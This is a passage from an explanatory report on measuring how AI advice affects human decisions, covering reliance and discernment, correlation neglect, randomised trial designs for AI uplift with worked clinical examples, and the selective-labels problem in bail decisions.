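All three groups lose far more decisions by picking the wrong cases to switch on than by switching too often or too rarely. Telling the trusting doctors to be more sceptical would recover at most 40 of the 160 decisions they lose, unless it also helped them choose which cases to switch on.

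But the split depends heavily on how much information the cases give about whether the AI or the doctor is right. Suppose the 310 disagreements come in two recognisable kinds. In 200 of them the scan is clear, and the AI is right 150 times and the doctor 50 times. In the other 110 the scan is blurred, and the AI is right 30 times and the doctor 80 times. Nothing else distinguishes one case from another. The best policy is then to follow the AI on clear scans and the doctor on blurred ones, which gives 620 + 150 + 80 = 850 correct decisions. Following the AI in only 170 of the clear cases, and the doctor in the rest, gives an expected 835. Against this benchmark, the selective doctors lose 15 correct decisions through their reliance level and 15 through poor discrimination. Their behaviour is the same as before, but the earlier calculation counted it as poor discrimination when they missed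 differences that weren't visible.

Guo and colleagues face this problem when they reanalyse published experiments, because almost every case in those experiments is unique. Their main calculation treats the observed data as the true pattern, which sets the ceiling too high. They checked it against a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held.

One of those experiments, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, had people answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but found that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often.

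### Higher accuracy without better judgement

People can gain from advice even if they have no idea when it is right. Suppose the doctors in the 1,000-case example switch at random in a share s of all disagreements. They make 180s right switches and 130s wrong ones on average, so their expected score is

750 + 180s − 130s = 750 + 50s

If they switch to the AI's answer in a fifth of disagreements, they make 760 right decisions. If a redesigned screen makes the advice look more authoritative and they switch in four-fifths, they make 790. The redesign adds 30 right decisions, but they are no better at recognising errors.

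Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the general version for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the AI's recommendation from the start and either accept or override it. If the AI is right with probability q and people accept a share a of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right, then

expected accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

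If an AI is right 70% of the time on decisions with two options, and people accept 70% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right, 58% of their decisions will be correct. That includes 49% from accepting right recommendations and 9% from overriding wrong ones. Accepting 90% gives 66%, and accepting all of them gives 70%. Accuracy rises steadily with acceptance but never exceeds the AI's own.

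How often people accept advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, their accuracy could be anywhere from 40%, if every override is a mistake, to 100%, if every override is correct. Overriding too often does rule out synergy, though. When an AI is right 90% of the time, only 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, so someone who overrides more than 20 must make more wrong overrides than right ones and end up less accurate than the AI alone.

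To test for discernment, researchers can compare how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice. The selective doctors switched to 67% of right advice and 38% of wrong advice. The trusting doctors also switched to 67% of right advice, but to 77% of wrong advice. If they had switched equally often but at random, they would have made about 785 right decisions instead of 770. They still made 20 more right decisions than they did alone, because the AI was more accurate than they were.

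Whether doctors switch to the AI's answer at random or because they recognise their own errors and the AI's matters once conditions change. Suppose the hospital starts to treat a new group of patients, and in every 1,000 cases there are now 180 where only the doctors are right and 130 where only the AI is. Switching at random would then lead to up to 50 more wrong decisions per 1,000, and the screen that encourages doctors to follow the AI would increase that number. Doctors who could recognise the AI's errors would make fewer of these wrong decisions.

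### What advice adds to existing knowledge

The counts show that people follow advice in the wrong cases, but not why. One possible reason is that people misjudge how much the advice adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically.

The model starts with the value of information. For any piece of information S, this is how much S could lower the expected loss if someone used it perfectly:

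v(S) = lowest expected loss without S − lowest expected loss with S

It can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore S. Let H be what the person knows and A be the AI's advice. A person who already has H gains only the marginal value of the advice:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This can be much larger or much smaller than v(A), the value of the advice to someone who knows nothing else. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy people, and they err independently. A person flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of being ill if the other's result is unknown, and an 83% chance if the other flags them too.

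To turn these percentages into values, suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and a million people are screened. With one source of flags, the best policy is to treat nobody, because even flagged people are probably healthy. All 1,000 ill people are then missed, as they would be with no flags, so v(H) and v(A) are both zero. With both sources, the doctor can treat the roughly 590 people who have two flags. She finds 490 ill people and raises about 100 false alarms, so the loss falls from 1,000 to 610. The AI's advice is worth 390 to her, although it would be worth nothing on its own.

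An AI can be very accurate alone and still add almost nothing to an experienced radiologist's reading of an X-ray if it detects the same things she does. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an AI will be a better adviser, because it may have improved only on things its users already know.

People also don't use advice perfectly. For a family of losses that includes squared error and the log loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

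realised benefit = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty is the expected distance between the decisions people make with the advice and those an ideal user would make. If it exceeds the marginal value, people do worse with the AI than they would alone. The equation assumes that people working alone make perfect use of what they know, so it leaves out one way an AI could help, by correcting someone who draws the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

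### Counting the same evidence twice

The behavioural penalty can have many causes. Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, where a person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence even though it rests partly on facts they have already counted. They cite experiments, including some by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, in which people made this mistake when combining several sources.

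An invented example shows how AI advice can do harm. Of 700 patients, 100 are ill. A blood test is positive for 80 of the ill patients and 120 of the 600 healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has an 80/200 = 40% chance of being ill. A miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so the doctor should treat only patients who are more likely ill than not. Even patients who test positive are probably healthy, so she treats nobody and misses all 100 ill patients.

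The hospital then buys an AI that flags patients on the basis of the same blood test. On their own, the flags are informative, because 40% of flagged patients are ill, compared with 4% of the others. But the doctor mistakes each flag for evidence independent of the test. The odds of illness before any test are 1 to 6. A positive test multiplies them by 4, to 4 to 6, because 80% of ill patients test positive and only 20% of healthy ones do. She then multiplies by 4 again for the flag and gets 16 to 6, or a 73% chance of illness. She treats all 200 flagged patients, of whom 120 are healthy, and still misses 20 ill patients. Her loss rises from 100 to 140.

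In this example the AI told the doctor nothing new. Advice can also do harm when it contains something new, as in a model by Amin and colleagues where a person estimates a quantity and her loss is the square of her error. Say a doctor knows 40 facts about a patient and estimates how many days the patient will stay in hospital. The AI reports only a single estimate, based on 20 facts, 17 of which the doctor already knows. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has, here 17/20 = 0.85.

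In the model, the precision of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If every fact is equally informative and the doctor's 40 facts have a combined precision of 1, the AI's 20 facts have a combined precision of 0.5. The doctor's knowledge of how long patients usually stay also has a precision of 1. These precisions give the following expected losses.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected loss |
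|---|---|
| Usual length of stay only | 1.000 |
| AI alone | 0.667 |
| Doctor alone | 0.500 |
| Doctor with AI, ideal use | 0.496 |
| Doctor with AI, treating its estimate as independent | 0.536 |

The AI alone lowers the loss by a third, so v(A) is 0.333. Its value to this doctor is only 0.004, because it combines three facts that are new to her and 17 she already has into one number. When she treats that number as independent, she gives the 17 shared facts too much weight, which carries a penalty of 0.040. The realised benefit is 0.004 − 0.040 = −0.036.

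The loss with correlation neglect has a simple formula. If T is the sum of the three precisions (here 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5) and a is the AI's precision, then

loss = 1/T + 2λa/T² = 0.400 + 0.136 = 0.536

The first term is the loss she would have if the advice were independent. The second is the added loss from the overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

The doctor in this model knows how accurate the AI is, and her only mistake is about the overlap. Real people may also trust the AI too little, which can partly offset the double-counting. If the doctor gave the AI's estimate a quarter of the weight implied by its precision, her loss would be 0.497, slightly better than working alone.

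*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) adds trust to the model and estimates it from ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight an ideal user would have. Correcting their trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points for users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and by almost nothing for users of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

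The clinical studies also suggest underuse, since clinicians in most of them rejected the majority of correct advice. So although theoretical work proves that correlation neglect can make advice harmful, these data don't show that it is the most common way advice does harm. Telling people to trust the AI more is also risky when correlation neglect is present, because scepticism may protect people who double-count shared information.

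### Low, medium and high overlap

Amin and colleagues use the model to work out whether the human alone, the human with AI, or the AI alone decides best as the AI improves. They assume the human always neglects the overlap. The table applies their formulas to the hospital-stay example. The AI's strength is its precision, and an AI of strength 1 has as much information as the doctor.

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
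|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50%, most of what the AI reports is new to the doctor. Even a weak AI then helps her, although she double-counts the information they share. The pair also outperforms the AI alone until the AI is considerably stronger than she is.

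When overlap is somewhat higher, a weak AI does harm because it mostly repeats what the doctor knows. A stronger AI adds enough new information to make up for this, and within a certain range of AI strength, the pair beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone. That range shrinks as overlap grows. In this example it disappears at 75% overlap, though the exact point depends on how much the doctor knows.

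Above that point, pairing the doctor with the AI is never the best choice. The hospital should rely on the doctor until the AI has as much information as she does, and on the AI afterwards. Two hospitals with equally accurate AIs could therefore have good reasons to use them differently if their doctors know different things.

To draw such a table, Amin and colleagues have to assume that overlap stays the same as an AI improves. They argue that it does if the AI picks up facts at random from a fixed pool, because it then learns new and familiar facts in constant proportions. The overlap would change if a new sensor changed the pool or if doctors started to pay attention to different things. There are no published figures yet for overlap in fields such as radiology, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

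### Whether automation eventually wins

In every row of the table, the AI alone is best once it is strong enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. That conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. An ideal user never does worse than the AI alone, since she could copy its answer, and she can do better by using anything she knows that the AI doesn't. In the model, the AI alone ends up ahead only because the doctor keeps double-counting however good the AI becomes.

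People might learn to avoid this, especially if the system helps them. An AI could list the facts behind its estimate, so that a doctor can see which ones she has already considered. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. With either change, the AI would have to be stronger before using it alone became the best option. It takes experiments to find out whether feedback and explanations help people use advice better in practice.

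The argument also assumes that the AI will become strong enough to replace the doctor, which may never happen. In the model, an AI can use only the facts it has access to, which might include test results but not how a patient looks when she walks in. Suppose overlap is 45%, and all the accessible facts together would give the AI a strength of 1.2. Automation is better only above 1.55, so the doctor with AI remains the best choice even after the AI has learned everything it can.

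In the model, the hospital must also choose one arrangement for all its cases. But in the earlier example with clear and blurred scans, it could instead let the AI decide the clear ones and the doctors decide the blurred ones. The hospital would then make 850 right decisions, compared with 800 under full automation, and no doctor would need to judge when to trust the AI.

Still, the claim fits some current situations well. In four of the seven clinical studies, the AI alone was more accurate than clinicians who had its advice. Bennouna places GPT-4o, a model more than two years old, in the region where the AI alone does best on ChatBench questions.

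There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a human decision-maker. The law may require one. With some exceptions, the European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Schoeffer and colleagues note that experts in high-stakes fields often keep the power to override an AI and bear final responsibility for the decision. When a human decides, a defendant who is denied bail can demand reasons from the judge, and a patient can tell her doctor that she fears surgery more than a missed tumour. Also, when many hospitals use the same AI, a single flaw can affect all of their patients, whereas doctors who think independently are less likely to all make the same mistake.

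These reasons apply only if the human really decides. A judge who approves every recommendation will get exactly the same score as the AI, and the defendant gets no second judgement. Keeping a human can also reduce accuracy. A hospital with the trusting doctors makes 30 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than it would with automation. It may reasonably accept that loss in return for accountability, but it can only weigh the two if it knows how well the doctors perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well they perform together.

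## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of assistance

A doctor who changes her diagnosis after seeing an AI's advice might have changed it anyway on a second look. Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from such influences in several ways, each with a different weakness.

Suppose a clinic wants to test an AI adviser, a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis. The clinic has old cases whose correct diagnosis later became clear, so it can score its 40 doctors without risk to patients. The doctors would get 70% of these cases right alone and 80% with the AI, so the true uplift is 10 percentage points, but the clinic doesn't know this.

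### Separate groups, or the same doctors twice

The simplest trial randomly assigns 20 doctors to work with the AI and 20 to work without it. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the effect of access to the AI. But with so few doctors, chance can easily put more of the better ones in one group. Suppose the AI raises scores by 10 points. If the AI group would have scored 72% alone and the control group 68%, the measured difference will be 82 − 68 = 14 points, which overstates the effect by 4.

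The clinic can reduce this risk by testing the doctors beforehand, pairing those of similar skill and randomly choosing one doctor in each pair to use the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends balancing the groups on experience with AI as well as on medical expertise, because people differ in how well they use these tools.

The groups may still differ in more than the advice. If the AI comes in a new program that also displays test results more clearly, the clinic will credit the AI with the benefits of the clearer display. The same guidelines recommend giving the control group an identical screen with the AI features switched off.

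Participants' expectations are harder to equalise between groups. A doctor who knows she has the AI may try harder because she expects to do well, or relax because she expects it to catch her mistakes. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers often can't keep participants from knowing whether they have an AI. These expectations distort a measurement of what the model itself can do, but they matter less to a clinic deciding whether to buy the AI, because its doctors will have similar expectations in daily practice.

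Alternatively, the clinic can run a crossover trial. A random half of the doctors diagnose one set of cases without the AI and then another set with it, and the other half work in the reverse order. The clinic compares each doctor's results with and without the AI, so differences in skill between doctors no longer add noise to the result. The effects of tiredness and practice also cancel out, because each condition comes second for half of the doctors.

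Carry-over, an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second, doesn't cancel. For example, doctors who start with the AI may learn something from its suggestions and remember it afterwards.

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 70% | 80% |
| With AI, then without AI | 80% | 74% |

The average is 80% with the AI and 72% without it, so the clinic estimates an uplift of 8 points instead of 10. If the doctors had instead come to rely on the advice and dropped to 66% once it was taken away, the estimate would be 12. Drug trials leave a gap between the two halves so that the first drug can wear off, but a gap won't make a doctor forget what she has learned. The clinic could use only the first halves, which give the correct 10 points, but it would then be comparing separate groups again. A crossover trial therefore suits a short test of an AI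 that gives answers without teaching much.

### Randomising cases or whole clinics

The clinic can also randomise cases instead of doctors. For each case, the program randomly shows or withholds the AI's suggestion. Researchers used this design in a trial of risk scores for bail decisions. The design estimates the average effect of showing the advice on a case, and it works even with a handful of doctors, as long as they see many cases.

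But the same doctor handles the cases with and without advice, so what she does on one kind can affect the other. Suppose she works faster on the cases with advice, without losing accuracy, and spends the time she saves on the rest. If this raises her score on the cases without advice from 70% to 73%, the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 7. The design also can't show the effect of giving a doctor advice on every case. She may then stop reading the notes closely, which she can't do in this experiment because half the cases come without advice.

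Advice can also spread between doctors. If those with the AI pass on useful tips and the control group's score rises from 70% to 74%, the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 6. Researchers can address this by randomising at the level where the sharing happens. A company that owns 20 clinics, for example, could give the AI to ten of them and compare their results with those of the other ten. The estimate then includes the effect of colleagues sharing advice within a clinic, which is appropriate if the company plans to equip whole clinics.

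Randomising clinics makes the estimate less precise because doctors in one clinic share patients, managers and habits. A trial of 20 clinics with ten doctors each therefore provides less information than a trial of 200 unconnected doctors. One local event can also distort the result. If a clinic with the AI gets a better scanner halfway through the trial, a tenth of the AI group has improved for a reason unrelated to the AI.

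### An answer before the advice

Counting how often doctors change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's requires recording their own diagnosis first. Without a randomised comparison group, any benefit of thinking twice gets counted as a benefit of the AI. For example, someone who abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. To remove this effect, the clinic can randomly assign some doctors to answer twice without advice. If their second answers are 2 points better than their first, a second look accounts for 2 points of the AI group's gain.

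In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether answering first also changes how people use the advice. They gave 650 online workers 12 questions each in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to compare language models. Everyone answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On those nine, a random half had to give their own answer first, and the rest could go straight to the chatbot.

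Among people who answered first, the chatbot's help corrected 54% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If x is the share of right answers without AI, then

uplift = 0.54 × (1 − x) − 0.10 × x

If AI assistance corrects 54% of the answers people would get wrong alone and spoils 10% of those they would get right, someone who scores 50% alone would gain 27 − 5 = 22 percentage points. Someone who scores 90% alone would lose 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 points, and the break-even score is about 84%. The two rates would probably be different for such a strong group, since people who know a subject well should be harder to mislead. Still, an AI can make people who are usually right less accurate, even if the share of wrong answers it corrects is five times the share of right answers it spoils.

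Answering first also seems to have made the choice of chatbot matter less. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered first. People who had committed to an answer may have let the AI influence them less, but they may also have written better prompts after working on the question themselves. If doctors in a clinic will normally open the AI straight away, a trial that makes them answer first may misestimate the uplift. Randomly assigning doctors to the two procedures would show how much answering first changes it.

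### Inserting errors on purpose

The effect of wrong advice is hard to study when the AI is usually right. If an AI is right on 90% of cases, a doctor who reviews 50 cases sees only about five wrong suggestions. Researchers can collect more data by replacing the AI's suggestion with a wrong one in randomly chosen cases. The choice must be random because an AI's natural mistakes tend to occur on hard cases, where doctors also do badly on their own. Comparing those cases with the rest would mix the effect of bad advice with the difficulty of the case.

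Suppose the clinic's doctors, who score 70% alone, score 84% when the advice is right and 44% when it is wrong. The overall uplift then depends on how often the AI errs:

| Share of wrong advice | Score with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the real rate) | 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 44 = 80% | +10 |
| 35% | 0.65 × 84 + 0.35 × 44 = 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 44 = 64% | −6 |

A trial with errors in half of the cases would make a useful AI look harmful. Researchers have to reweight the results to the real error rate before they report any overall effect. Reweighting assumes that doctors respond to a wrong suggestion in the same way however many they have seen, but a doctor who notices several errors in her first ten cases may stop trusting the AI. The errors must also be realistic, since a suggestion that no real AI would make is easier to reject.

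Nobody can ethically plant wrong diagnoses in the care of real patients, so these studies use old or invented cases. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe much more artificial tasks, in which participants recommend medicines for aliens. Anyone can take part, and no participant brings medical knowledge that the researchers can't control. But Lai and colleagues note that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real work.

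### When the AI needs its own score

All of these trials measure augmentation. If the clinic might automate some diagnoses or wants to claim synergy, it needs a third condition in which the AI decides the same cases alone and is scored in the same way. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. Chang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question from each model.

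A published benchmark score is an unreliable substitute for testing the AI alone on the experiment's own cases, because it usually comes from different cases and can change a great deal with how the questions are asked. Many leaderboards require a model to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first. On one such leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 84% on MMLU overall but only 48% on high-school mathematics. Chang and colleagues tested the models on their own questions with both single-letter and free-form answers. Single-letter scores differed from the scores of people using the same model by 21 points on average, while free-form scores differed by 10. A clinic that used a single-letter score for the AI alone might therefore report synergy when its doctors had only outscored an AI that wasn't allowed to work through the problems.

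An AI-alone score also cannot replace the trial with people, however carefully it is measured. Across individual questions, the correlation between the accuracy of the models working alone and the accuracy of people using them was only about 0.45. If the two had differed only by measurement noise, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

People's prompts explain much of the discrepancy. The person entered the question nearly word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. People often asked a related but different question or left out information needed to solve the problem.

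Doctors may leave relevant information out of their prompts. One who types "chest pain, age 55" will get different advice from one who pastes in the whole record. The AI-alone condition should use the whole record, since an automated system would. If the clinic running the experiment also saves what the doctors typed, it can find out how many mistakes came from incomplete prompts and how many from rejecting good advice.

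### Two abilities for each person

The clinic may also want to know which doctors benefit most. Raw scores are a poor guide when doctors see different cases, because anyone who happened to get hard ones looks weak. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In its simplest form,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

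where P is the person's chance of answering correctly. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use this approach to give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Call them θ and κ. A simplified version of the idea is

alone: ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − difficulty

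with AI: ln(P / (1 − P)) = κ − difficulty

Suppose two invented doctors each diagnose a case of difficulty 1. Dr Adams has θ = 0 and κ = 1.5, so her chance of a correct diagnosis is 27% alone and 62% with the AI. Dr Brown has θ = 1 and κ = 1.2, so hers is 50% alone and 55% with the AI. Dr Brown is better alone, but Dr Adams is better with the AI and gains far more from it. A clinic that employed both and had one AI licence would do better to give it to Dr Adams.

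Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. They call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms they are augmentation, because the comparison is with people working alone.

They also found that the two abilities are distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) puts the statistical evidence for separating them at about five times its standard error. People who were better at theory of mind (working out what others know and think) did better with AI but not alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people are better at judging what information the AI has and lacks, and adapt their messages accordingly. But the study didn't randomly assign theory of mind, so a related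 trait, such as patience or skill with words, could be responsible.

High-ability people still did best overall, while low-ability people gained most. The choice of scale can produce part of this pattern. If an AI adds one unit of ability to everyone, a person with a 50% chance of being right rises to 73%, but one with a 90% chance rises only to 96%. The weaker person gains almost four times as many percentage points from the same increase in ability.

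People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that they weren't simply copying its answers. However, in data from ChatBench, which used the same two models, Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model almost never got right alone but that people using it answered correctly. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the person the correct answer. The way people asked evidently helped, but they may still have copied the final answer.

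### What the control group may use

So far, the control group has had no tools at all, but doctors rarely work that way. They look things up, consult databases and ask colleagues. Suppose the clinic ran four trials of the same AI, each with a different control condition. In every trial, doctors with only the AI score 80%.

| Control condition | Control group's score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 70% | +10 |
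| Web search | 75% | +5 |
| An older AI | 78% | +2 |
| Usual practice, including databases and colleagues | 82% | −2 |

All four results are correct, but they answer different questions. Comparing the AI with no tools shows how much it adds to doctors' own knowledge. Comparing it with an older AI shows whether a clinic that already has the older one should upgrade. Comparing it with usual practice shows that the AI shouldn't replace the databases and colleagues doctors already consult, though it might still be worth adding to them. If doctors who have the AI as well as their usual tools score 85%, the uplift over usual practice is 3 points. A report therefore has to state which resources each group could use.

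Isolating the effect of assistance is difficult because AI is now part of many ordinary tools. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of programming assistants, which came after years of simpler software that completed lines of code. Search engines also now display answers written by AI, so researchers who choose web search as the control condition have to decide whether those answers count as part of it.

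One advantage of using the previous AI as the control is that participants needn't know which version they have. Chang and colleagues described both of their models to participants only as an "AI Chatbot". But evaluators who only compare each model with the one before can miss a large cumulative change. Five successive models that each add 3 points would produce five unremarkable trials and a total gain of 15 points. Another of Paskov and colleagues' experts called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators could see the total gain by also keeping one fixed comparison, such as doctors with no AI.

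### Being offered the AI and using it

Outside the laboratory, a clinic can offer doctors the AI but can't make them use it. Suppose it randomly offers the AI to half of its doctors, and 60% of those offered it use it. Suppose also that the doctors who would use it are already somewhat better diagnosticians than the others.

| Doctors | Share | Score if not offered | Score if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
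| Would use the AI | 60% | 72% | 82% |
| Wouldn't use it | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 76% |

The effect of the offer is 76 − 70 = 6 points. The effect of use, among the doctors who use the AI when they get the chance, is 82 − 72 = 10 points. The clinic never sees the 72%, because it can't tell which doctors in the control group would have used the AI. But it can work out the effect of use from figures it does have:

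effect of use = effect of offer / difference in use = 6 / (0.60 − 0) = 10

The 6 points are an average over everyone who got the offer, although only 60% of them gained anything. If some control doctors had found a way to use the AI, the clinic would subtract the percentage of control doctors who used it from the 60%.

More obvious calculations overstate the effect because the users were better to begin with. Comparing users with non-users gives 82 − 67 = 15 points. Dropping the non-users from the AI group but keeping the whole control group gives 82 − 70 = 12 points.

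The division is valid only if the offer affects scores solely through use, so the definition of use matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as users if they use the tool for more than 80% of tasks. Suppose only 40% of the clinic's doctors pass that mark, and another 20% use the AI on half of their cases and also gain from it. The calculation becomes 6/0.40 = 15 points, which is too high for the frequent users because the 6 points include the occasional users' gains.

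The guidelines make the effect of the offer the main result and the effect of use a secondary check. This is sensible because the effect of the offer depends only on the random assignment. The effect of use also doesn't measure how much the AI would help the 40% who ignored it, who might gain more or less than 10 points if the clinic forced them to use it.

### Experiments during a roll-out

If every doctor already has the AI and the clinic can't take it away, the clinic can still randomly encourage some of them to use it, for instance with a reminder or a short training session. Suppose 70% of the encouraged doctors use the AI and the encouraged group as a whole averages 77%, while 40% of the other doctors use it and that whole group averages 74%. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in usage gives 3/(0.70 − 0.40) = 10 points.

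This is the effect on doctors who use the AI only because of the encouragement, which may differ from the effect on enthusiasts. The division also magnifies errors. If the training session teaches some medicine and raises scores by 1 point, the estimate becomes 4/0.30, or about 13 points. A plain reminder teaches no medicine but may hardly change how many doctors use the AI. If it raises use by only 5 percentage points, dividing by 0.05 multiplies every error in the scores by 20.

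Companies often introduce a new tool in stages because they can't install it everywhere at once. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse these staged rollouts, although they cost little. Suppose the company with 20 clinics equips four of them each month, in random order. It can then compare the clinics that have the AI with those still waiting. If accuracy rises from 70% to 83% in the equipped clinics and from 70% to 73% in the waiting ones, perhaps because cases were easier that season, the uplift is 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points. Comparing only the equipped clinics before and after would have given 13.

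The order in which clinics get the AI has to be random, or at least unrelated to how well they would have done without it. An order set by technical limits, such as which region can get the software first, may be good enough. But if the company starts with the clinics whose managers are keenest, it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of good management. Clinics that know the AI is coming may also postpone other improvements, which makes the AI look better than it is. Once the last clinics have the AI, there are none without it left for comparison.

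A holdout is a random share of doctors or cases that the company leaves without the AI after everyone else has it. By continuing to compare the two groups, the company can see whether the uplift changes as the software, the doctors and the patients change.

Withholding the AI from some doctors entirely measures a different effect from withholding it on a random subset of each doctor's cases. Doctors who never get the AI show how the clinic would perform if it had never bought the system. Withholding the AI on random cases shows how doctors who are used to it would perform if the system failed. If doctors have come to depend on the AI, the uplift will look larger when cases are held out, because the doctors working without it have lost some of their skill.

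If the AI works, patients in the holdout are worse off. With 10,000 patients a year and a 10% holdout, an AI that raises diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points would have prevented about 100 wrong diagnoses a year in the holdout. The company can limit this harm by keeping the holdout small and setting a review date in advance. It can also leave cases where a mistake could be fatal out of the holdout, but then it learns nothing about the AI's effect on those cases.

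## Measuring uplift when some outcomes are never observed

The clinic could score every diagnosis because the right answer later became clear, whatever the doctor had decided. For many other decisions, the choice itself determines which outcomes anyone observes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends him the money, so nobody finds out whether a rejection was a mistake.

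Bail decisions have the same problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must deposit cash to go free before trial or can be released on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. If the judge chooses a signature bond and the person commits a new offence, the mistake is visible. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done under a signature bond, so nobody can tell whether cash bail was necessary.

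Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to measure the effect of advice on such decisions despite the unobserved outcomes, and apply their method to a trial in Dane County. In the invented examples below, "release" means a signature bond, "bail" means cash bail, and a person is "safe" if they would not commit a new offence if released.

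### Why the visible cases mislead

Suppose a court randomly shows a judge an AI's recommendation in half of 2,000 cases.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 425 |
| Released, new offence | 140 | 75 |
| Bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without advice, the judge released 700 people, and 140 of them (20%) committed a new offence. With advice, the judge released 500 people, and 75 of them (15%) did. The judge's accuracy on cases with a known outcome therefore rose from 80% to 85%, which looks like an uplift of 5 percentage points.

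But the judge also released 200 fewer people. A judge who released only the ten most obviously harmless people would have a nearly perfect record on the cases with known outcomes, no matter how many safe people had to post bail. A fair score has to count unnecessary bail as a mistake, but those mistakes are all among the cases whose outcomes are unknown.

Researchers could try to estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that people held on bail would have behaved like released people with similar records. That is risky because the judge may have had reasons for holding them that no record contains, such as something a lawyer mentioned at the hearing.

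### How the unknown part cancels

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, so

error rate = P(offends, released) + P(safe, bail)

where P is the share of all cases. The court's records give the first term but not the second. However, every safe person either went free or got bail, which means that

P(safe, bail) = P(safe) − P(safe, released)

The records also show P(safe, released), so the only unknown left is P(safe), the overall share of safe people. Nobody knows this share, but random assignment makes it equal in the two groups, apart from chance. When researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, it cancels:

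change in error rate = change in P(offends, released) − change in P(safe, released)

In the example, this is (75 − 140) − (425 − 560) = −65 + 135 = 70 more errors per 1,000 cases. With the advice, the judge avoided 65 releases that would have led to a new offence but put 135 more safe people on bail. The judge's decisions got worse, although accuracy on the visible cases improved.

The result is the same whatever the true number of safe people.

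| Safe people per 1,000 | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 140 + 0 = 140 | 75 + 135 = 210 | +70 |
| 700 | 140 + 140 = 280 | 75 + 275 = 350 | +70 |
| 860 | 140 + 300 = 440 | 75 + 435 = 510 | +70 |

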